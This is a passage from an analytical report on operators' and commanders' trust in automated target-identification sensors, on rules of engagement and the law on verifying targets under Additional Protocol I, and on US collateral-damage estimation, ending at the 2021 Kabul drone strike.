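where T is present trust, T* is the level that the machine's current behaviour would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. Trust changes fastest just after the fault and then more slowly, closing about 63 per cent of the remaining gap in each period of length τ. This kind of model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Trust therefore lags behind the machine, so a crew may distrust a system for some time after a repair, or go on trusting one that has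 just broken.

A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error did. People kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. The new watch on the *Gettysburg* did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was faulty. A machine's worst behaviour affects trust most, and a poor start has a lasting effect even if reliability later improves. Researchers have estimated the reliability below which trust collapses at 90, 70 and 60 per cent in different systems, so no general figure exists.

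Distrust can also last because operators who switch off an automatic controller can no longer see how well it would have done. This may be why trust in the pasteurisation experiments never fully recovered when reliability improved. Sensors are easier to observe, because a pilot who must see a target before firing can still read the radar's label first and then compare it with what the aircraft turns out to be. Requiring visual identification can therefore produce a record of how often the sensor is right, provided someone writes the comparisons down.

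People can also come to trust a machine too much after it has worked well for a long time. When they have several tasks, they tend to miss the failures of a highly reliable automatic system, although they catch almost all of them if watching the system is their only job. Experienced pilots also missed failures, as did people in experiments where faults were rare. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene for more than a day before the ship ran aground.

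Automation bias includes following a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because it gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier studies in which people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Crews may therefore be less watchful when their sensor has done well in tests.

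Some inattention is sensible. Lee and See noted that an operator with other duties who checks a nearly perfect machine only now and then may be dividing attention well, even if a few errors get through. In a missile battery, one missed error can kill an aircrew, which justifies far more checking than the error rate alone would suggest. In the experiments, people were substantially better at noticing later failures after doing a monitoring task by hand for ten minutes.

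Choosing sceptical operators might not help catch automation failures. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggested that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

### West Point cadets and the public

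Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when that advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cited the *Vincennes* as an example, saying that its Aegis system had identified the aircraft as an airliner. That overstates what Aegis did, because it could not recognise aircraft types.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first studied both kinds of error among civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned only a little are the most overconfident.

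In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a required course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

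Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then keep or change it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

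| Result | Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, adviser described as well tested | With advice from such an adviser, right or wrong | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as still in testing | With advice from such an adviser, right or wrong | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
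| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted for personal differences | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 per cent is 20 of 516 rounds, and the 9.0 per cent is 143 of 1,592. Both totals include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead. When the advice was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

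Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the survey described the adviser as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues interpreted this as calibrated trust. But the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that did not predict performance. Commanders can make the same mistake if they know a new sensor only from a report. The paper's summary table gives higher overall rates of changing answers, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues did not explain the difference, so the contrast between the two descriptions is more dependable than the exact rates.

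The 45 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice is probably a poor measure of distrust. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it evidently includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. If cadets were right as often in these rounds as in practice (77 per cent of the time), such cases would account for roughly 200 of the 229 recorded rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that their measure could not separate distrust of the machine from cadets' confidence in their own answers.

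The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but several things other than military training might explain it. The public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the adjustment could not fully allow for nationality, because the cadets attended an American academy while the comparison group came from nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. Kahn and colleagues answered that recognising aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge, but people's willingness to believe an adviser called "AI" may have changed.

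The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey, and none of them commanded a battery or had to face the consequences of a mistaken shot. The test also could not show whether they would have missed a threat that the machine failed to report.

### Officers and ground controllers

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The versions varied nine features at random, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

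Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Trust averaged 0.47 in the versions with the most deaths, about 0.3 lower than in those with two or fewer. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted shared control by people and machines (0.68) more than full autonomy (0.59) or purely manual operation. Their trust in full autonomy fell further when the system carried out strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 over no regulation, and US regulation raised it almost as much. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

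Officers read scenarios that included how many people the technology had killed and saved, which no commander knows when writing a rule. The sample was also small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, in which Lushenko described the same kind of survey, reported nearly 100 good responses from a convenience sample that did not represent the US military. Lushenko cited a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. A US Army laboratory has also measured 114 soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons during table-top games, simulations and live exercises.

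Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers could support the use of AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. A permissive rule of engagement is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote it trust the sensor.

An older dispute concerned drones flown by remote pilots. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, drew on their research among the ground controllers who direct air strikes near friendly troops. According to Lushenko's summary, they had found that the controllers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire. Some interviewees imagined drone pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional connection to the soldiers below.

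One critic, writing for War on the Rocks, objected that the two scholars had not said how many of the controllers had ever called in a strike from a drone. A second reply on the same site noted that the survey data dated from 2014 and 2015, and that drone crews had since had to earn the trust of other forces. A response from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) accepted that part of the distrust reflected a real limit of the sensor. Drone pilots saw the ground in high definition, but through a narrow "soda straw" view that gave little context. Better cameras could widen the view, but controllers who distrusted the distant pilots needed experience working with them.

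### The commander who signs the rule

A crew decides whether to believe a sensor on a particular night, but a commander who approves rules of engagement decides for every crew and every night the rules are in force, including the least experienced crew and nights when the IFF equipment fails. The rule has to be cruder than a good operator's judgement unless its drafters add conditions, as Poland did when it required several indications to agree.

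*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. Commanders can delegate the authority to fire but remain accountable for how others use it. After the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, the American co-commander of the operation lost his post, although two fighter pilots had fired the missiles.

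Commanders usually know a sensor's test record only second-hand. A staff officer may summarise months of trials as "99 per cent accurate", which leaves out the weather, the jamming and the types of aircraft involved, and does not show how many of the sensor's warnings will be right. Lee and See found that reputation and gossip shape trust among people with no direct experience. A general is likely to hear about a fatal error sooner than about a thousand uneventful flights, so commanders may distrust a sensor more than the crews who use it every day. A commander who has seen only a successful demonstration may instead trust it more than the crews do.

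Hepworth and colleagues also described mission command, in which leaders set a goal and limits and leave subordinates to work out how to reach it. It depends on mutual trust and on the subordinate's competence at the assigned task. A commander can ask a lieutenant what the contact looked like, what else it might be and how sure the lieutenant is, and the lieutenant knows that a careless answer will have consequences. A classifier gives a label and perhaps a probability, and faces no consequences for a wrong answer.

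Questioning people is an imperfect safeguard, though. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* who reported a descending aircraft apparently believed his own report. Engineers can also test a machine in ways no commander can test a lieutenant, for example by replaying the same radar data thousands of times with small changes. Their findings apply to every unit that runs the same software, and any flaw they miss is also present in all of those units.

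### Blame or doubt

A strict rule may reflect fear of blame more than doubt about the sensor. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which psychologists consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A commander whose forces shoot down an airliner will face an inquiry, but an enemy aircraft that gets away may attract no attention.

A commander's fear for their career could make a firing rule too strict. Suppose a mistaken shot is four times as bad for the country as letting an attacker through. By the formula for the firing threshold, crews should then fire when the target is at least 80 per cent likely to be hostile. If the mistaken shot would also end the commander's career, the commander may treat it as nine times as bad and demand 90 per cent. The rule would then forbid every shot between 80 and 90 per cent, although the country would be better off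 if crews took them. A more accurate sensor would lift more targets above 90 per cent, but the commander would still have the same reason to set the threshold there.

Lushenko's survey weakly supports this account. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, and Lushenko suggested that such approval might shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. But the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and officers might instead see congressional approval as a sign that somebody has examined the weapon properly.

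Fear of blame can also loosen rules of engagement, and may have done so after the attack on the USS *Stark*. Organisations can build overtrust into their procedures. Kahn and colleagues pointed out that if standing instructions tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who issued the instructions are at fault, not a biased operator.

Accountability also does some good. Airline passengers have no say in the rules, and a commander who must answer for their deaths has a strong reason to consider their safety. The distortion arises when the penalties for the two kinds of error are out of proportion to the harm each does.

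Good evidence from realistic trials should lead to a looser rule if a commander doubts the sensor, but it will have little effect if the commander fears blame. In that case, a minister's written acceptance of the risk might have a large effect. Poland's change in October 2026 does not show which motive matters more. The government publicly defended the new procedure, which may have reassured officers, but the growing threat had also made holding fire more dangerous. Outsiders can rarely separate the motives, because most rules are secret and officers have little reason to write down a fear of blame.

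### Earning trust in steps

Lee and See noted that people trust engineers they have never met because the profession is educated and regulated. Certification could build similar trust in a sensor or weapon, particularly if the certifying body is independent of the manufacturer and of the unit that wants the equipment. To support trust in the system under particular conditions, the certificate would have to state the weather, distances, jamming and traffic in which testers tried it, and it would need renewal after major software changes. Lee and See also thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better than a more capable one that its users could not understand.

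Exercises let commanders and crews see how the machine behaves. If it always works, crews learn little about its limits and may even learn to stop checking it. Planners can insert false alarms, broken IFF equipment and friendly aircraft off their planned routes, practice that the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. Commanders who take part learn what a failure looks like on the screen and how long a crew needs to notice it, which they are unlikely to learn from a summary of test results.

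People cannot learn to trust a system they never use, so a commander can delegate to it gradually. At first, pilots would treat the sensor's output only as advice and still identify each target by eye, while staff recorded whether the two agreed. The commander could then allow crews to fire on the sensor's evidence alone in a narrow set of cases, such as fast, low objects inside a zone closed to all friendly and civilian flights. If the sensor's record stayed good, the commander could add more cases. If a serious fault occurred, the commander could withdraw the permission until engineers understood it. This resembles mission command as Hepworth and colleagues described it, in which a commander states the intent, assigns roles, sets constraints and then monitors progress.

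A sensor's record from quiet periods contains many harmless aircraft and very few hostile ones, so it is a much better test for false alarms than for missed enemies. The enemy may also save its best deception for the day it attacks. As the sensor keeps proving right, crews will tend to check it less. Commanders could counter this by still requiring a visual check on a random share of intercepts after they have delegated the decision. These checks would keep the record up to date and the pilots in practice, but would sacrifice range and time on those flights.

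## What the law requires before an attack

Commanders must obey the law of armed conflict whatever the rules of engagement permit, even when those rules let crews fire on a sensor's evidence alone. The law requires an attacker to verify the target but not to see it, and it sets no numerical threshold for how sure the attacker must be.

### Duties in Additional Protocol I

The main source of law on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage.

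Article 57 sets out the precautions required before and during an attack, which Quéguiner (2006) examined clause by clause in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also warn civilians whom an attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

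Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

An attacker who has authority to fire must still verify the target. Quéguiner noted that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update the information and check that the target has not changed.

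The Protocol had 174 parties in 2023, according to Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). The United States is not one of them. Neither are Israel, Turkey and Iran, according to Sassòli and Quintin's *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (2014). Customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds these countries, and lawyers generally regard the duty to verify as part of it. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet already contained the Protocol's verification clause word for word.

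### Verifying an aircraft

Article 57's detailed steps protect civilians on land and do not apply as such to attacks on aircraft in flight. In air combat, the Protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Sassòli and Quintin concluded that attackers must still verify their targets in the air, because otherwise they cannot distinguish civil aircraft from military ones. They thought verification was probably the only one of the attacker's precautions that also applies there.

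The most detailed guidance is in a manual on air and missile warfare that HPCR, a research programme at Harvard University, published in 2009. Military, government and humanitarian experts agreed its text, which is not binding. Rule 40 requires all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective before anyone attacks it, and adds that verification "ought to use the best means available under the prevailing circumstances". It lists nine kinds of relevant evidence:

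- visual identification
- responses to radio warnings
- infrared signature
- radar signature
- electronic emissions
- identification codes
- the number of aircraft and their formation
- height, speed, track and other flight characteristics
- information from air traffic control

Visual identification comes first on the list but has no special status. A pilot above the clouds may therefore lawfully fire at an aircraft that nobody has seen, for example if controllers have tracked it continuously from an enemy air base and its radar signature matches an enemy type.

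The duty to verify can, though, require a pilot to look at the target. If the other evidence conflicts, a fighter is already close and there is time to look, a pilot who fires without looking has not done everything feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, says in its commentary on the Protocol that attackers should seek more information even when doubt is slight. Several authors think this standard is too high.

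Getting close enough to verify a target may be dangerous. After NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, when aircraft flew high to protect their crews, the British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers argued that a crew need not go closer if the risk is too great. But if the lack of verification creates a real danger of hitting civilians, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger, he argued that the crew must not attack. Sassòli and Quintin endorsed this view. Applied to air combat, it would let a pilot keep the advantage of range but require the pilot to hold fire while serious doubt remains.

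### What counts as feasible

Britain, France, Germany, Canada and several other countries define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The British military manual lists factors for a commander to weigh, including the urgency of the attack, the available weapons, the weather, the presence of civilians and the risk to the commander's own troops. A staff with a week to study a building can check far more than a Patriot crew with one minute.

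The United States prefers to call for "practicable" precautions and to judge commanders by whether they acted reasonably. Some lawyers, including Americans, fear that a "feasible" standard puts the heaviest burden on the best-equipped countries. Sassòli and Quintin thought that "feasible" does demand more than "reasonable", but they conceded that nobody can tell from the conduct of armed forces which standard customary law reflects.

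Which checks are feasible also depends on staff. Human Rights Watch accused Hegseth of replacing the services' top lawyers and abolishing teams that had worked to limit civilian harm. A government that dismissed the people who would have made a check could hardly argue later that the check was not feasible. A committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the UN's war crimes prosecutor found that commanders have a duty to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

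### How certain an attacker must be

Armed forces and legal bodies describe the necessary certainty in different words.

| Standard | Who set it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful | US rules-of-engagement card for Iraq | Order to troops |
| "Near certainty" | US policy for some counterterrorism strikes | Policy stricter than the law |
| Treat as civilian if "substantial doubt" remains | British military manual | Britain's reading of the law |
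| The certainty that is reasonably achievable in the circumstances | ICRC guidance on civilians who take part in fighting | Non-binding guidance |
| Hold back if a reasonable attacker would | HPCR manual | Non-binding restatement |
| Whether it was reasonable to believe the target was a combatant | UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, 2003 | Court judgment |

The strictest standard in the table was "near certainty," which the Obama administration adopted in 2013 for strikes outside areas of active fighting. It required near certainty both that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The other standards concern only what or whom the attacker is aiming at.

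In its 2015 law-of-war manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may still attack despite some doubt if they judge in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department stressed that the law does not prevent quick decisions in intense fighting.

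Critics of the presumption feared that it would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also writing for Articles of War, called the term "presumption" a misnomer. Schmitt supported the change but accepted that the word might make troops too cautious, because pilots ask whether a target is lawful rather than whether the evidence rebuts a presumption.

None of these standards gives a number for how certain an attacker must be. According to Schmitt, this is because the tolerable amount of doubt depends on the circumstances, above all on the target's value if the identification is right and the harm that would follow if it is wrong. A commander should also discount the target's value for the chance that the weapon will miss or that destroying the target will not have the intended effect. This closely resembles the firing threshold described earlier.

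The ICRC's guidance lists the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would cause as factors in how much doubt is acceptable before an attack. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the value of the target, which Schmitt treats as central. The difference matters because a commander who badly wants a target may overrate its value and so persuade himself to accept more doubt.

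### When a machine gives a probability

If a classifier reports a 90 per cent probability that an object is hostile, that figure is information for the person deciding whether to attack, but it does not legally settle the question.

The legal question is whether the target is a military objective, but a sensor's confidence figure may cover only the aircraft's type. Quéguiner described a similar gap in Iraq in 2003, when US forces attacked senior leaders based on satellite-phone positions. The equipment could locate a phone, but someone else might have been carrying it. Quéguiner found such attacks hard to reconcile with the duty to identify the individual. A commander must also know what base rate the figure assumes.

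Even a reliable 90 per cent estimate that an object is hostile has no fixed legal meaning. If a wrong shot would be as bad as sparing a hostile object, as might be true of an unmanned object flying towards a power station, the threshold formula requires 50 per cent certainty and the crew may fire. If the object may be an airliner and a wrong shot would be 50 times as bad, the formula requires 98 per cent and the crew should hold fire. A single cut-off built into the system for all situations would therefore be too strict in some and too lax in others.

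The law also limits use of the formula, which can favour firing at something that is probably harmless. Schmitt and two other scholars argued in 2016 that an attacker must presume civilian status whenever most of the evidence points to it. On that view, an attacker may not fire at an object that is more likely to be civilian than military, however valuable the target might be.

Rules of engagement can still set a minimum probability for a particular place and type of target. Crews would have to hold fire even above that minimum if other evidence pointed to a civilian. Recording the probability would also help investigators, because it would show part of what the crew knew when it fired.

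### Civil aircraft and Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet air defenders had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. A fighter had followed the airliner, but the International Civil Aviation Organization found in 1993 that the Soviets had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it by sight.

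The organisation's member states responded by adding Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. They adopted it unanimously on 10 May 1984, and even the Soviet delegation joined the applause, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved*. ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) needed 102 ratifications and took effect in 1998.

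Under Article 3 bis, states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept one, they may order it to land but must not endanger the people on board. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence against an armed attack. This near-total ban helps explain why peacetime rules often require pilots to look at an aircraft before firing. Poland is not a party to the war in Ukraine, so the article protects a lost light aircraft over Polish territory.

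In war, the law of armed conflict protects civil aircraft, because the Chicago Convention does not limit the freedom of action of the countries involved. Under the HPCR manual, an airliner is presumed in case of doubt not to be contributing to military action, and it does not lose its protection merely by entering a no-fly zone. It can lose protection by carrying troops, gathering intelligence or clearly resisting interception. Even then, an attack is lawful only if diverting the airliner to land is not feasible, there is no other way to control it, the circumstances are grave enough and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The attacker must also warn the crew when circumstances permit.

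The *San Remo Manual on International Law*, a 1995 restatement of the law of war at sea, is similarly strict. Only "an immediate and imperative military requirement" would seem to justify attacking an enemy airliner with innocent passengers. The San Remo manual applies its presumption in case of doubt to every aircraft that is exempt from attack, while the HPCR manual applies its own mainly to airliners. Sassòli and Quintin criticised the narrower version because the number of passengers affects how much harm an attack would do, not whether the aircraft is a lawful target.

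These protections help only if the attacking crew knows, or at least suspects, that the aircraft is civil. The men on the *Vincennes* thought they were facing an F-14, so they did not consider the conditions for attacking an airliner. Canada's military manual advises forces to ask a doubtful aircraft to clarify its status and permits an attack if it does not. That is reasonable only if the aircraft can hear the request, and the *Vincennes* sent most of its warnings on a military frequency.

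### Where rules of engagement go beyond the law

Rules of engagement cannot authorise what the law forbids, so a "weapons free" order does not suspend the duty to verify. The commander who gives it needs good grounds to believe that no civil aircraft are among the unidentified contacts, for instance because the airspace is closed and controllers have confirmed that civil traffic has left.

Some rules of engagement only restate the law. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition commanders ordered aircrews not to release weapons in populated areas without positive identification, which repeated the legal duty to verify targets. Other rules are stricter, such as the American rule over North Vietnam that required visual identification when the law would have accepted other evidence.

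Rules against friendly fire also go beyond Article 57, which protects civilians and others with special protection but does not mention an attacker's own or allied aircraft. The coalition's requirement for two independent sources in 1991 mainly protected its own pilots, because their aircraft made up most of the traffic over Iraq.

The Polish military may have gone further than wartime law requires in November 2026, when it decided not to shoot down a drone because of possible damage on the ground. Most of the experts who drafted the HPCR manual rejected a duty to consider damage from a falling aircraft. The Protocol gives some support to the opposite view, because its rules on protecting civilians cover air warfare that may affect people on land.

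Governments have a reason to describe strict rules as policy, because saying that the law requires their restraint helps to create customary law that will bind them later. During the Vietnam War the Pentagon's general counsel described extensive limits on bombing to spare civilians. Parks later objected that these limits were political and went far beyond the law, but Sassòli and Quintin noted that the United States had not declared this. *Rules of Engagement* gives American military lawyers several non-legal reasons for limiting fire, including world opinion and the risk of escalation.

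### Who answers for a mistake

Courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to attack. The Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 test also depends on the information available to the person considering the attack.

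Ignorance is a weaker defence if the attacker could have found out the truth. Quéguiner described the duty to verify targets as one of effort rather than result, so a mistaken attack can be lawful. But an attack on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information, and decision-makers are responsible if they misjudge good information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

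A state can be responsible for an attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians, so an honest mistake about the target will usually fall outside it. Sassòli and Quintin argued that states are also responsible for negligence. That could matter when one part of a government has information that another part lacks. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites officials who described such a gap in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab. Courts rarely rule on such questions. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996, and Washington agreed to pay the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

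The committee on the 1999 bombing reasoned that if a force's precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not show that they were generally inadequate. Sassòli and Quintin added that a force must still learn from its failures. They cited a claims commission that faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a repetition after one of its air attacks missed the planned targets. By the same reasoning, a mistake is harder to excuse if the force already knew of a fault in its identification system.

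### Better sensors and the human check

States don't have to buy better sensors, but those that have them must use them where they reasonably can. Sassòli and Quintin wrote that more may be expected of forces that fly drones, because drones supply precise information in real time. The British manual applies this reasoning to munitions. It says unguided bombs remain lawful, but new technology changes the standard for choosing between weapons. Two air forces fighting each other may therefore have different legal duties to check their targets.

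Technically advanced countries object that this penalises investment. Sassòli and Quintin replied that a country with precise weapons may also lawfully attack targets that a less precise force must leave alone, and that it may save scarce weapons for the cases that matter most.

If a sensor eventually identified aircraft more reliably than pilots do, it would be the "best means available", and a rule that let a pilot override it after a glance would be hard to defend. Fogarty's remark that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone is consistent with this. Current evidence does not show that sensors are more reliable in general, since recognition software that does well in familiar landscapes can fail badly in new ones. The Pentagon nevertheless plans to rely more on machines. Its April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it,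 according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Even if a sensor identified targets better than people do, not every human check would be legally suspect. The duty to verify targets limits attacks and never requires anyone to fire. A person who can only veto a shot cannot cause an attack that the sensor would have prevented, unless the crew reads the sensor less carefully because they expect someone else to check afterwards. The legal problem would arise if a person could fire despite contrary evidence from the sensor.

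A weak veto harms civilians if it lets missiles through to a city. The HPCR manual requires a party under attack to take necessary precautions, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control. This probably does not oblige a battery to fire at any particular object, but it means that a government defending its own population cannot assume that one more check before firing is always more humane.

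## Identifying people and vehicles on the ground

The duty to verify a target applies in full to attacks on people, vehicles and buildings, but it is often harder to meet on the ground than in the air. An aircraft's type, route and perhaps radio code help to show whose it is. A drone's camera can show a man's face, clothes and car clearly without showing whether he is a lawful target.

Fighters in many recent wars have worn no uniform, and civilians living near them may carry rifles, use radios and drive the same pickup trucks. Observers have to infer a person's status (whether they belong to an enemy force) or judge their conduct, such as burying a bomb beside a road. Conduct can change within the hour, and civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack only while they are doing so. Lawyers disagree about when that period ends.

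Civilians vastly outnumber fighters in most places, and a commander cannot clear a city the way controllers can clear a block of airspace. Because fighters are such a small share of the population, even if an observer rarely makes mistakes, most of the people they label as fighters may be civilians. Intelligence narrows the search to a few houses or cars, which raises the share of fighters among the people observed, but the result then depends heavily on whether those are the right houses or cars.

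### How planners prepare a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction originally meant for official use only, is the fullest public account of how American planners prepare a strike. Planners have to answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that excessive for the military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

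Positive identification comes first, and analysts must stop without it. The Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), define positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. Staff establish it while they develop the target, and forces check it again before they attack. For a building, planners outline the target on an image and work out what each part is used for, because a military base may contain a clinic or a school. If analysts have no image less than 90 days old, they must warn the commander of the extra risk.

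Analysts also study the "pattern of life", the daily movements of people in and around the target. This can show whether the target behaves as the intelligence predicts, and when the fewest civilians are nearby.

Next, analysts estimate the danger to civilians at up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, wide enough to cover the weapon's aiming error and its blast or fragments. If nothing civilian lies inside, the analyst rates the danger low and stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and accepts tighter limits on the weapon, which shrink the area.

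| Level | What the analyst considers | Limits on the attack if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest hazard area for almost any conventional weapon | None |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Type of weapon |
| 3 | Particular weapons and fuses | Weapon and fuse |
| 4 | Further measures, such as bursting a guided bomb inside the target or underground | Weapon, fuse and sometimes direction of attack |
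| 5 | How many civilians the attack would probably harm | Depends on the number |

Even a low estimate leaves some risk to bystanders. At the first three levels, someone standing unprotected at the edge of the hazard area may face up to a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. The limits also have drawbacks, because a bomb that explodes underground may fail to destroy the target, and a fixed direction of attack may expose the aircrew to enemy fire.

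At level 5, analysts multiply three numbers:

expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in the hazard area whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. If the hazard area includes 1,000 square metres of a block of flats, four people occupy each 100 square metres at night, and the factor is 0.25, the estimate is 10 casualties. If one person occupies each 100 square metres by day, the estimate falls to 2.5.

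Rules of engagement may then set a cut-off for expected civilian casualties. If the cut-off were 5, a commander with ordinary authority could approve the daytime attack but not the one at night. Planners classified targets above the cut-off as sensitive, and according to the 2009 slides, only the President or the Defense Secretary could approve attacks on them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cut-off was 30. The cut-off determines who must take responsibility for an attack, but an attack within it may still be unlawful, since five deaths may be excessive for a minor target.

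US doctrine dropped the cut-off for expected civilian casualties in 2018, and the Pentagon maintained that its remaining procedures were rigorous enough. Defense Daily quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who argued that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept.

A more basic weakness of the estimate is that it assumes planners have identified the target correctly. People inside a building classified as purely military do not count as civilians, so if the building is really a school, the estimate may be zero. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff observed that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentification, which the later calculations cannot correct. The method also leaves out passers-by nobody could predict, weapon malfunctions and secondary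 explosions.

All this takes time, so when a target appears suddenly, a forward controller or an aircrew may make a quick verbal estimate instead, which the Joint Chiefs call "a degraded mode".

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla that surveillance teams had watched for eight hours. The missile killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

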